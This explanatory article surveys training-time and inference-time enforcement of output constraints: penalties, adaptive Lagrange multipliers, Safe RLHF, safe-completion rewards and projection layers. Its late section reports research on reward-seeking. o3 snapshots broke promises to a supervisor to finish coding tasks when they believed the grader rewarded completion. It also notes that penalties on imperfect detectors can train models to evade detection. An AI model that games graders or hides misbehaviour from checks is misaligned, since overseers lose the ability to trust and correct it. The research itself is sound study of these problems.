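# Inference-time and training-time enforcement of constraints on model outputs

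## Kinds of output constraint and the points where they can be enforced

An output constraint is a rule about what a machine-learning model may produce. Some constraints are numerical, such as a rule that a network controlling a robot must not drive a motor past its limit. Others concern text, such as a rule that a reply must parse as JSON (a standard format for passing data between programs) or must not explain how to build a weapon. Developers can enforce these rules at training time, by changing the model so that it breaks them less often, or at inference time, by leaving the model unchanged and acting on its inputs or outputs while it runs. The choice affects how reliably a rule holds and how many different rules one system can enforce. The more reliable methods often handle a narrower range of rules.

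### Models, weights and constraint sets

A model is a function f(x; θ) that turns an input x into an output y. The weights θ are adjustable numbers, and a large language model has billions of them. A loss measures how far an output is from the target output in a training example, and a training step changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Inference means running the trained model to get an output, without changing its weights.

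Suppose a model with a single weight computes an airline refund as θ times the fare, with both amounts in hundreds of dollars. At θ = 0.5 and a fare of 3, the output is 1.5. If a human agent paid 2.4 in the same case, the squared error is 0.81, and its slope with respect to θ is 2 × (1.5 − 2.4) × 3 = −5.4. A gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.01 raises θ to 0.554 and lowers the squared error to about 0.54. The squared error doesn't include a ceiling on refunds. If the training records include enough goodwill payments above the ticket price, θ can rise above 1, and every refund the model then computes will exceed the fare.

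Language models learn in the same way, but their outputs are tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A tokenizer turns the prompt into a token sequence, the model gives a probability distribution over the next token, and the response is sampled one token at a time (*Test-Time Safety Alignment*, 2026). In *L3Ms*, Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024) write the basic training loss as the average of −log π(next token | tokens so far), where π is the model's probability. A token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Because each token is drawn at random, a model that nearly always follows a rule can still break it on a given run.

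For an input x, the constraint set C(x) contains every output the rule allows, and an output in this set is called feasible. For a customer who paid $300, the set of allowed refunds is C(x) = {y : 0 ≤ y ≤ 300}, so a refund of $340 is infeasible. *CAffNet* (2026), which builds linear limits into neural networks, uses the general form A(x)y ≤ b(x), a system of linear inequalities whose coefficients may depend on the input. The refund limits are two such inequalities, y ≤ 300 and −y ≤ 0. Other constraint sets are the same for every input, and *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) gives static actuator limits and portfolio weights as examples.

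*Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) assumes that C(x) is never empty and always convex, meaning that a straight line between two allowed points stays inside the set. With text, C(x) is a set of strings, and there is no straight line between two JSON documents. This is one reason why methods for numerical networks do not carry over to language models unchanged.

### An airline assistant with four rules

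Suppose an airline's assistant answers customers and can issue refunds. Its requests to the payment system must be valid JSON. It must not refund more than the fare the customer paid, state a fare when its confidence is low, or issue a refund before the customer has confirmed.

Tests of AI agents already include rules like these. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for conversational agents, requires the agent to list the details of an action and get an explicit yes before it changes a booking. The sample airline instructions in *EVA-Bench* (2026), which evaluates voice agents, have the agent explain beforehand whether a refund will go to the original payment method or to travel credit. Under its general guidance, the agent should admit that it lacks information when it is uncertain. These rules are all written instructions to the model, which are a weak form of enforcement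 because an instruction in the prompt changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow but blocks none of them.

The uncertain-fare rule has a real precedent. In November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The policy on the airline's own website did not allow this. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and was refused the discount. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it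 may not have been a language model. A syntax check would not have caught the error, though, because the answer was fluent and well formed.

Suppose the assistant handling the $300 ticket emits `{"booking": "K7Q2", "refund": 340}`. The output is valid JSON, but it refunds $40 too much. If the customer has not yet agreed to anything, it also breaks the confirmation rule.

### Every output, the average, or a stated probability

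"Refunds must not exceed the fare" could mean several things. Let c(x, y) be the refund minus the fare, so that a positive value is a violation. Following the forms that Dhillon and colleagues set side by side, the rule can require:

- c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every input and every output the model can produce;
- E[c(x, y)] ≤ 0, so that the excess is at most zero on average;
- P[c(x, y) ≤ 0] ≥ 1 − ε, so that the cap holds with at least a stated probability (a chance constraint).

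An example with ten refunds shows how these rules differ. If nine are $20 under the fare and one is $150 over, the average excess is −$3, so the average rule holds, as does a chance rule with ε = 0.1, but the rule for every output fails. If the one bad refund is instead $15,000 over the fare, the average rule fails too, but the chance rule still holds because nine refunds in ten remain within the cap. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, object to chance constraints because these treat all violations alike, so a rare one can be arbitrarily large. The average rule has the opposite weakness, since it can allow frequent violations. If nine refunds are $10 over the fare and one is $100 under, the average excess is −$1, so the average rule holds even though the system overpays nine customers out of ten.

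A common method of safety training limits the average harmfulness of a model's replies, which lets very safe replies offset unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, two replies have harmfulness scores of −10 and 5, where anything above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model passes even though one of the replies is unsafe. The paper also reports an experiment on a language model whose average score was already under the limit, although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Further training against the average did not make the model safer, while training against individual violations reduced the number of unsafe replies.

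Averages can hide even more when there are several rules. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) points out that different groups of inputs may violate different requirements, so that every requirement holds on average but no group satisfies all of them. The airline's assistant might respect the cap but skip confirmation on domestic tickets, and ask for confirmation but exceed the cap on international ones. An average suits a constraint like a monthly compensation budget, where a cheap case offsets an expensive one, but none of the assistant's four rules works that way.

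A rule that holds for every output also holds on average and with any stated probability, but the converse is not true. A chance constraint, which sets a minimum probability of compliance, is also a constraint on an average. Dhillon and colleagues rewrite it using the mean of an indicator that equals 1 when the output complies and 0 when it does not, with 1 − ε as the threshold. They add that a rule for every output is difficult to enforce in practice, especially when the distribution of inputs is unknown.

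Training on a finite sample makes it difficult to guarantee that a model meets a constraint on every output. Boero and colleagues study models trained to meet a constraint with probability one, but they define success by a weaker standard, a chance constraint. With high probability over the choice of training data, the learned model must satisfy the constraint on at least a 1 − ε share of inputs from the same distribution. At ε = 0.001, a million conversations could still contain a thousand violations. Even that figure does not cover the case an airline would worry about most, a customer who is trying to talk the assistant into overpaying, because that customer is not a random draw from the training distribution.

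Enforcement can be soft or hard. Soft enforcement trains the model to violate constraints less often, but does not rule violations out. Hard enforcement prevents violating outputs from being released, whatever the model has learned.

### Rules a program can check and rules that need judgement

A mechanism can only block what it can recognise. Valid JSON is easy to recognise. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) used a standard Python library to test model outputs against a schema, a formal description of the fields and types a document must have. A program can check a length cap, such as 100 words, just as mechanically, and it can check the refund cap the same way if it has the fare.

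Peng and colleagues judge whether a reply is harmful with a cost function that is itself a trained model, fitted to human labels of safe and unsafe replies. A reply counts as safe when its score is zero or lower. Even a filter that blocked every reply with a positive score would let through harmful replies that the model scored too low. Dhillon and colleagues mention anecdotes of the opposite error, in which language models refused to explain how to "kill" a process in Unix, which only means stopping a program.

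Some rules fall between these cases because a program can check them, but not from the text alone. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a system for vetting the actions of AI agents, distinguishes whether an action is well-formed from whether it is permitted. Permission may depend on the state of the database, what the user has already seen, an earlier authorisation, or whether the agent has tried the same operation before. For example, a $200 refund on a $300 ticket is acceptable once, but a second would bring the total above the ticket price.

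The airline's four rules come out as follows.

| Rule | Form | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | Every output | The text alone |
| Refund at most the fare | Every output | The amount and the fare on record |
| No fares the assistant is unsure of | Stated probability of being right | An uncertainty estimate, tested against past answers |
| Pay only after confirmation | Every output | A record of the conversation, and judgement if the customer's reply is vague |

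*τ²-Bench* requires an explicit yes, which makes the last rule more mechanical, because a program can verify "yes" much more easily than a hedged reply such as "fine, I suppose".

### From the loss to the outside world

*Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes training-time from inference-time alignment. Training-time alignment replaces the weights θ of a model M with new weights θ′, so its answer to an input x is y = M(x; θ′). Inference-time alignment leaves M unchanged and wraps it in a defender D, so the user receives y′ = D(x, M). A company that rents its model through an interface and has no access to the weights can use only the second form. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) stresses that this form is also modular, since developers can attach the extra component to an existing model. That component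 may well contain a trained model of its own, but the weights of the model it protects stay fixed.

Within these two families there are seven places where a rule can act. In the order in which an output comes into being, they are:

1. The loss. Developers add a term that grows with the size of a violation. With a weight chosen in advance, this is a fixed penalty.
2. The weight update. The training procedure alters a step, or corrects the weights after it, so that they stay in an allowed set.
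3. The raw output. A projection replaces a forbidden point with the nearest allowed one, and $340 becomes $300.
4. Each token. The software that samples the text blocks tokens that would break a formal rule. A gentler version, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes, adds a weighted reward to each token's log-probability. A bonus of 0.7 roughly doubles a token's odds against one with no bonus, but the other token can still come up.
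5. The finished output. A separate check blocks or replaces a complete reply, or the system samples several replies and keeps the one with the best score.
6. The decision to answer. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, describes a selection function that takes a prediction with its uncertainty estimate and either returns the prediction or abstains, for instance by passing the case to a human expert.
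7. The interface to the world. A tool gate, which is code outside the model, allows or refuses each action the model requests. At this point, as *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes, safety depends on the sequence of executed actions and no longer only on the content of a reply.

Only the loss and the weight update enforce constraints by changing the weights. Enforcement can be hard or soft both in training and at inference. At inference time, the defender in Xu and colleagues blocks requests it classes as high-risk, which is a hard constraint. For other requests, it applies a soft constraint by putting a written risk report before the user's prompt and letting the model respond. Grontas and colleagues train a network with a projection as its last layer, which still keeps outputs inside the allowed set after training, up to a small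 numerical tolerance. They write that penalties in the loss, by contrast, "offer no guarantees at inference time".

Some rules can't be enforced at every point. Peng and colleagues doubt that projection is feasible for safety in language models, since it would mean searching all possible replies under a cost function with no explicit formula.

Later enforcement points generally have more information. A token-level check has the text so far, an output filter has the whole reply, and a tool gate can also consult the booking database and the log of earlier payments. But fewer remedies remain at later points. By the time a request for $340 reaches the gate, the assistant may already have promised the customer the money, and the gate can stop the payment but can't take back the promise.

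### Three meanings of "coverage"

Papers on these methods often report a figure called coverage, and they use the word for three unrelated quantities.

In work on structured text, "coverage" means the share of wanted rules that a tool can handle, for which "rule coverage" is a clearer name. Geng and colleagues count a schema as declared covered if the tool accepts it without an error, and as empirically covered if the outputs in their experiments then satisfied it. True coverage would require the tool to permit exactly the outputs that the schema permits, which they do not measure because a schema can have infinitely many instances. The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage. Results on the hardest set of GitHub schemas they tested show why both declared coverage and the compliance rate are needed. A small language model with no enforcement tool "accepted" all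 of the schemas and complied with 13%, while OpenAI's service accepted 9% and complied with all of those.

In work on abstention, coverage is the share of requests that the system answers, called the answer rate here. The accuracy-coverage curves in Rabanser's thesis plot accuracy against it. If the airline's assistant answers 700 of 1,000 questions about fares and 14 of those answers are wrong, its answer rate is 70% and its selective risk, the error rate among the answers it gives, is 2%.

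Conformal prediction is a statistical method that outputs a set of candidate answers, and its coverage is the probability that the set contains the true answer. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure. Each of N past questions with known answers gets a score for how poorly the true answer fits the model's prediction. The cut-off is the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, which is the 90th for 99 questions and α = 0.1. For a new question, the set contains every candidate whose score does not exceed the cut-off. In this example, it includes the true answer with probability at least 90%, provided that the new question is exchangeable with the old ones. The assistant might return {$280, $300} as the possible fares. The literature also writes this set as C(x), although it contains candidates for the true answer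 and is unrelated to the set of outputs a rule permits.

The 90% is an average over inputs, so the rate could be 99% on domestic fares and 81% on international ones if the two are equally common. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* reports a similar gap between questions about inventions and questions about landmarks. The standard method met its target overall, but only the adaptive version came close to it within each category.

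A system can also reach full coverage in any of these senses without being very useful. A tool can accept every schema but enforce none, and an assistant can answer every question but get some wrong. For prediction sets, *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) notes that always returning every possible label trivially satisfies the coverage requirement, so the sets must also be as small as possible.

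## Training with penalties and with adaptive weights

The earliest place to act on a rule is the training loss. Write f(θ) for the ordinary loss, g(θ) for the quantity that the rule limits, such as the average amount by which refunds exceed fares, and b for the limit. The developer wants to solve this problem:

minimise f(θ) subject to g(θ) ≤ b.

A common shortcut is to add a fixed penalty, minimising f(θ) + w·g(θ) for some chosen weight w. This works with the existing training setup and any g that has a gradient, and it adds little computation to each training step. But the formula doesn't include the limit b, so the developer can only reach it indirectly, by guessing w.

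Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this shortcut is often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. They grant that it is sound for convex problems, where some weight gives the penalised and constrained problems a common solution. That weight is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable loss would fall if the developer relaxed the limit slightly. But training a neural network is rarely a convex problem, and nobody knows the multiplier in advance.

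### A rule that no fixed weight enforces

Their smallest example replaces the model's weights with a single number x. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 (about 1.571), subject to sin x ≤ 0.5. Cos x decreases throughout this interval, so the best choice is the largest x that satisfies the constraint, 0.524. The objective there is 0.866 and the multiplier is 0.577.

The penalised version minimises cos x + w·sin x. For any w ≥ 0 this curve arches upwards, so its lowest point is at one of the two ends, where its height is 1 (at x = 0) or w (at x = π/2). Any weight below 1 therefore gives x = π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. Any weight above 1 gives x = 0, which is well within the limit but leaves the objective at 1. At exactly w = 1 the two ends tie. Setting w to the true multiplier, 0.577, doesn't help either, because the right answer is then the highest point on the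 curve, at 1.155.

The same thing can happen in a large network. Suppose a developer plots the best achievable loss against the limit. Minimizing a weighted sum can only reach points on the curve's convex envelope, so it misses any limit where the curve rises above the envelope. To check for this, the developer would first have to solve the constrained problem.

Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties that apply only to the violation. With w·max(0, sin x − 0.5), the penalized objective is 0.866 at the right answer and 0.5w at the far end, x = π/2, so any w above about 1.73 puts the minimum in the right place. Training can still miss it. At w = 2, gradient descent that starts above x = 1.107 moves to π/2. *Constrained Deep Networks* (Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues, 2019) describes another weakness of violation-only penalties, which appears when several rules compete. Once an output meets a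 rule, the penalty for that rule and its gradient are both zero, so nothing stops a step that fixes a violation of a second rule from breaking the first, and training can swing back and forth between them.

### Seven runs for one target, and a grid of twenty weights

Even where a suitable weight exists, finding it takes trial and error, and every trial is a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits while keeping at most 50% of its weights active. A penalty weight of 0.001 left 84.5% active and a weight of 1 left 25.3%. Bisecting between the two gave 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and finally 50.5%, which was within their tolerance of one percentage point. In their timings, a penalised run took about 8.2 minutes and a run with an adaptive weight 8.3 minutes, so the seven-run search took nearly an hour, whereas a single adaptive run can reach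 the target. Overshooting was harmless on this easy task, since training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven runs.

In their other experiment, the constraint conflicted with the task. A linear classifier had to sort 400 points into two equal classes while giving class 0 an average predicted probability of at least 70%. Without the constraint, that average was about 50% and accuracy was 99.75%. The researchers tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, first as fixed penalty weights and then as step sizes for an adaptive weight.

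| Value | As a fixed weight: average probability, accuracy | As a step size: average probability, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 50.0%, 99.75% | 50.3%, 99.75% |
| 0.01 | 50.0%, 99.75% | 70.0%, 84.25% |
| 1 | 54.2%, 99.50% | 70.0%, 84.25% |
| 2.15 | 75.0%, 74.00% | 70.0%, 84.25% |
| 4.6 | 88.9%, 50.25% | 70.0%, 84.25% |
| 100 | 99.5%, 50.00% | 70.0%, 84.25% |

None of the 20 fixed weights came within a point of the target, while 15 of the 20 step sizes for the adaptive weight did. The closest fixed weight met the rule and reached 74% accuracy, compared with 84% for the adaptive runs, partly because it overshot the target by five points. This failure is milder than the one in the cosine example. The adaptive weight settled at 1.83, between two values on the grid, and the researchers say a finer search might well have found a working penalty. The grid shows how narrow the range of working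 weights is for someone tuning by hand.

### How the weight adjusts itself

The adaptive weight is a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which usually starts at zero. Training repeats these steps:

1. Measure the violation, g(θ) − b.
2. Multiply it by a step size η and add the result to λ. If λ would become negative, set it to zero.
3. Take an ordinary gradient step on f(θ) + λ·g(θ).

The weight λ grows while the model violates the constraint, so training puts more emphasis on satisfying it. When the model satisfies the constraint by a margin, λ shrinks and training focuses more on the task again. Setting η = 0 keeps λ constant, which gives a fixed penalty.

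The classifier shows why the step size matters little over most of the grid. With the average probability near 50% and the target at 70%, the violation is 0.2. At η = 0.01, λ grows by 0.002 per step and could reach 1.83 in roughly 900 of the 10,000 steps. At η = 0.0001, λ can grow by only about 0.2 over the whole run, and it did end at 0.2. A poor step size makes training too slow but leaves the problem unchanged, while a poor penalty weight changes the problem being solved. The updates need only a few extra scalar operations. Measured overhead per run was 5.2% for the classifier, which trains in seconds, and 1.6% for the digit network.

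Plain multiplier updates can oscillate because λ reflects past violations. λ peaks when the model first satisfies the rule, so training pushes the model further into compliance than the rule requires. λ then falls, perhaps too far, and the violation returns. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, show the effect on a product xy, where one player moves x to raise the product and the other moves y to lower it. The balance point is (0, 0). With a step size of 0.1, the pair (1, 0) moves to (1, −0.1), then to (0.99, −0.2), and continues around the origin. Each step increases the distance from the origin by about 0.5%, so after a full turn of 63 steps the pair is 37% further away than at the start.

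The usual theory for such updates shows only that the average over all steps converges. But developers deploy the last model, and averaging the weights of many large models is not a practical substitute. Li and colleagues therefore predict the next gradient for both the model and the multiplier, and use the prediction to correct the update. They prove that the last model converges to the optimum if it can represent any distribution over replies. For a real network, they prove only that the last model reaches a neighbourhood of the optimum.

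Ramirez and colleagues use a different remedy, a PI controller, which makes λ depend on the current violation as well as the accumulated one. The multiplier can then begin to fall while a violation is still shrinking, which damps the updates. On their cosine problem, plain updates either circle the answer or get stuck at an end of the interval, while sufficiently damped ones reached the correct x at every limit tested between 0.1 and 0.8. The controller adds an extra setting to tune.

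Kervadec and colleagues cite earlier work on image segmentation and 3D human pose in which simple quadratic penalties beat training deep networks with Lagrange multipliers. Those penalties applied only to violations, so the results don't contradict the case against weighted sums. Kervadec and colleagues instead propose an extended log barrier, a loss term that rises as an output approaches the limit from the allowed side. Unlike a violation-only penalty, it still affects training when the model already meets a constraint.

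### When a penalty is the better choice

Ramirez and colleagues recommend that developers first decide whether the quantity is a preference or a requirement. A penalty suits something to discourage, such as long-winded replies, where no particular threshold matters much. The airline's refund cap should be a constraint because it has a threshold that nobody wants to exceed for a better fit to past refunds. If the allowed set has a convenient structure, they recommend enforcing it directly, for instance with a projection layer. Small problems without such structure can use classical solvers, which need too much computation for large networks. For large networks, they suggest plain multiplier updates, with damping if those oscillate.

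They also answer several objections. They concede that penalties are convenient and often give acceptable results, but argue that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as compliance. They add that stated limits help accountability, because raising a limit is a visible change that someone can contest, while lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning. Another objection is that constrained problems are hard to solve when the network is non-convex and each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the violation. They reply that the penalised problem is just as noisy and non-convex, and that using a penalty only moves the difficulty to choosing the weight.

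The most serious objection is that a constraint met on the training data may fail on new data. Optimisation makes this worse because the best solution usually lies exactly on the limit, as x = 0.524 does, which leaves no margin. If the airline's model keeps its average excess at exactly zero on past bookings, a small shift in next month's bookings is enough to push it over the limit. Ramirez and colleagues answer that requirements enforced by penalties need not generalise any better. That is a fair defence of multipliers against penalties, but both are soft enforcement, and it gives no reason to prefer either to a check that runs on each output.

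### Preference scores and refusals as penalties

Developers seldom have a formula for g when the rule concerns what a chatbot writes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of replies, and a second network, the reward model, learns scores that predict their choices. The standard formula gives the probability that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B as 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the replies' scores, so a lead of 2 points corresponds to 88%. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely, while a penalty with fixed weight β discourages drift from the starting model. If annotators mark down harmful replies, the reward model combines harm and helpfulness into one score, which amounts to a fixed penalty on harm with an unspecified weight.

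Li and colleagues give the ideal result of such training. A reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(S/β), where S is the reply's total score, including penalties. Since the exponential is never zero, every reply the starting model could write remains possible. Suppose a penalty puts a harmful reply 1 point below the alternatives and β = 0.2. Its odds fall by a factor of e⁵, about 148, so a reply that used to appear once in 100 attempts now appears about once in 14,700, or about 68 times in a million.

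Refusal training rewards the model for declining the right requests. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain why OpenAI moved away from it. They gave o3, a model trained this way, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It fully answered the request written in neutral engineering language and refused the blunter one. Training had taught it to decide based on the apparent intent of the request, and the content of the answer had little effect.

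For GPT-5, OpenAI scored the answer instead. One model grades its safety s and another its helpfulness h, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is h × s. A severe violation has s = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A polite refusal that offers useful alternatives might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. In a controlled comparison with refusal training, on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, the new reward made models safer on requests of unclear intent and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. It also made them more helpful and their remaining failures less severe. The reward is still a fixed trade-off between helpfulness and safety, so a reply with h = 0.9 and a borderline violation at s = 0.8 gets 0.72, more than the fully safe refusal.

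### Safe RLHF and its successors

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought the multiplier into this kind of training. Crowdworkers checked each reply against 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model whose score is positive for harmful replies. They wanted every reply to have a cost of at most zero but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. During training, the multiplier λ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

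After three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, the share of harmful replies to the test prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also rated the final model as more helpful. These gains can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round also added new human labels and, from the second round on, prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful replies. A comparison with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, isolates the multiplier's effect better. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the multiplier, as judged by GPT-4.

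Safe RLHF depends on its cost model, which classified 95.6% of test replies correctly in the first round but only about 85% in the next two. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) attribute some of the errors to keywords. In one example, the cost model scored a reply as unsafe even though the assistant had refused to help someone get into government databases and called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". They also object to learning costs from rankings. Five replies to a prompt give ten pairwise comparisons but only five safe-or-unsafe labels, so training the model to rank one harmless reply below another can make it classify the lower one as unsafe. Their own cost model learns from the labels alone and agrees with human judgements about 92% of the time.

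Pandit and colleagues also replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only to violations. They prove that if rewards are at most R and the weight is at least R/ε, the best solution exceeds the cost limit by no more than ε. With rewards between 0 and 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, the weight would have to be at least 100. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model in about 60% of comparisons with existing methods. However, the word "certifiable" in the title somewhat overstates the result, because the theorem describes a perfect optimum and in practice the researchers use a moderate weight without working out R. Their penalty also applies to the average cost, so safety compensation is still possible.

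Peng and colleagues avoid this by applying the cut-off to each reply before averaging. In each training batch, they score safe replies by helpfulness alone and unsafe replies by helpfulness minus λ times their cost. The averaged violation can never be negative, so plain updates can no longer lower the multiplier λ.

In a further successor, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) address the failure on new data by setting aside part of the data for a final safety test. To give the model some margin, they train it under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, which requires the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay within the limit. The test then computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost, and the procedure returns the model only if that bound is within the limit. Otherwise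 it returns "no solution found".

Suppose the held-out replies have an average cost of −0.05 with a standard deviation of 2, the limit is zero, and the developer accepts a 10% risk of passing an unsafe model. With 4,000 replies the upper bound is −0.05 + 1.28 × 2/√4000, or about −0.01, and the model passes. With 400 replies the bound is about 0.08 and the same model fails, because there is too little evidence that it is safe.

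In 30 trials on a small model, with the same 10% tolerance, the procedure never returned an unsafe model. That is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, so the result fits the guarantee but shows little more. In another experiment, the researchers tightened the cost limit in five stages. On held-out data, Safe RLHF missed the two strictest limits and the new method met all five, although they ran each only once. The guarantee covers the average score from the cost model on prompts like those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues say it can weaken if users start rephrasing requests to evade detection.

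Other successors change the constraint or the training method. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its mean, and SafeDPO (2025) uses supervised learning to pursue the Safe RLHF objective. That paper's own method makes the trade-off at inference time.

### What a penalty teaches when the check is imperfect

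A penalty discourages only the violations that the check detects. Suppose the airline's model gains 1 extra point for customer satisfaction from one kind of improper refund and loses 10 points each time the check detects one. If the check catches 20% of these refunds, the expected penalty is 2 points and training suppresses them. If the model gives a plausible explanation with each refund and the check catches only 5%, the expected penalty is 0.5 points and training makes them more common. Raising the penalty to 30 points would fix this case but would also triple the penalty for every false alarm. More generally, penalising what a detector flags can train the model to avoid detection while continuing the behaviour.

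A capable model may also learn, more broadly, to work out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and measures it by how much a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader. A reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made the grader's rewards conflict with the developers' intentions. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, using a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only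 by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

They ran this on two snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The early snapshot did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests had a similar effect. Its average shift towards the grader's preference across their measurements rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

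These snapshots are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding environments they tested. As a possible side effect, both versions of the documents made the early snapshot break fewer promises than before, perhaps because the documents mention honesty so often.

The 9% figure still raises a concern about relying on penalties. If developers noticed the broken promises and penalised them, the late snapshot would probably improve a great deal, because it already keeps its promises when it believes that the grader rewards honesty. But the penalty might change only that belief, and the model could go back to breaking promises wherever it believes nobody is grading. More varied training examples may not help, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards gets full reward on the new examples too, which leaves training with nothing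 to correct.

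## Projecting a numerical output onto the allowed set

A network trained with penalties or multipliers can still break the rule on a new input. When the output is a list of numbers, a developer can prevent this by ending the network with a projection, which moves any forbidden output to the nearest allowed one. For a raw output y_raw, the projection returns the point z in the constraint set C(x) that minimises ‖z − y_raw‖², the sum of squared differences between the two lists. An output already in C(x) is its own nearest point, so it doesn't change.

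The airline's refund is a single number that must lie between zero and the fare, so projection means clipping it to that range. On the $300 ticket, a raw refund of $340 becomes $300, −$20 becomes $0, and $180 stays at $180. The clipping works the same way whatever the network's weights are.

Projection takes more work when a rule links several outputs. Suppose a model computes refunds for two passengers on a $400 booking, in hundreds of dollars, and their total must not exceed the price, so y₁ + y₂ ≤ 4. A raw output of (3, 2) is 1 over the limit. The shortest path back meets the line y₁ + y₂ = 4 at a right angle, so both refunds fall by half the excess, to (2.5, 1.5), a distance of about 0.71. Cutting only the first refund, to (2, 2), would also satisfy the rule, but it would move the output by a distance of 1.

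Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, give the general formula for one linear rule a·y ≤ b, which earlier researchers had used to train stable controllers:

y = y_raw − a × max(0, a·y_raw − b) / ‖a‖²

Here a = (1, 1), so ‖a‖² = 2 and the correction is (0.5, 0.5). With two or more inequalities, the nearest point generally has no such formula, because satisfying one inequality can violate another.

### Alternating between two easier sets

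Πnet, the projection layer that Grontas and colleagues built, gets around this by splitting the constraint set into two sets that are each easy to project onto. For linear rules the split works as follows:

1. Give each expression that has a limit its own variable. In the refund example, a third number t stands for the total.
2. Let A be the set of points that satisfy every equation, including definitions such as t = y₁ + y₂. Projecting onto A takes a matrix multiplication and a shift.
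3. Let B be the set of points whose variables are within their limits, here t ≤ 4. Projecting onto B is clipping.

A point that lies in both sets obeys all the rules. Simply projecting onto A and B in turn would lead to such a point, but usually not to the one nearest the raw output. Πnet therefore uses the Douglas-Rachford iteration, an established optimisation algorithm that keeps a running point s and pulls it towards the raw output. Each round has three steps:

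1. Project s onto A and call the result z.
2. Compute 2z − s, which overshoots z by as much as z moved. For the original outputs, take a weighted average of this point and y_raw. Then clip everything to its limits and call the result w.
3. Add a multiple of w − z to s.

After K rounds, the layer stops and returns the outputs in z. The table shows the refund example starting from (3, 2, 5), with equal weights in the average and a multiple of 1.

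| Round | Refunds in z | Total | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | (2.667, 1.667) | 4.333 | 0.333 |
| 3 | (2.556, 1.556) | 4.111 | 0.111 |
| 4 | (2.519, 1.519) | 4.037 | 0.037 |

The excess falls by a factor of three each round, and after eight rounds it is below 0.0005, or five cents.

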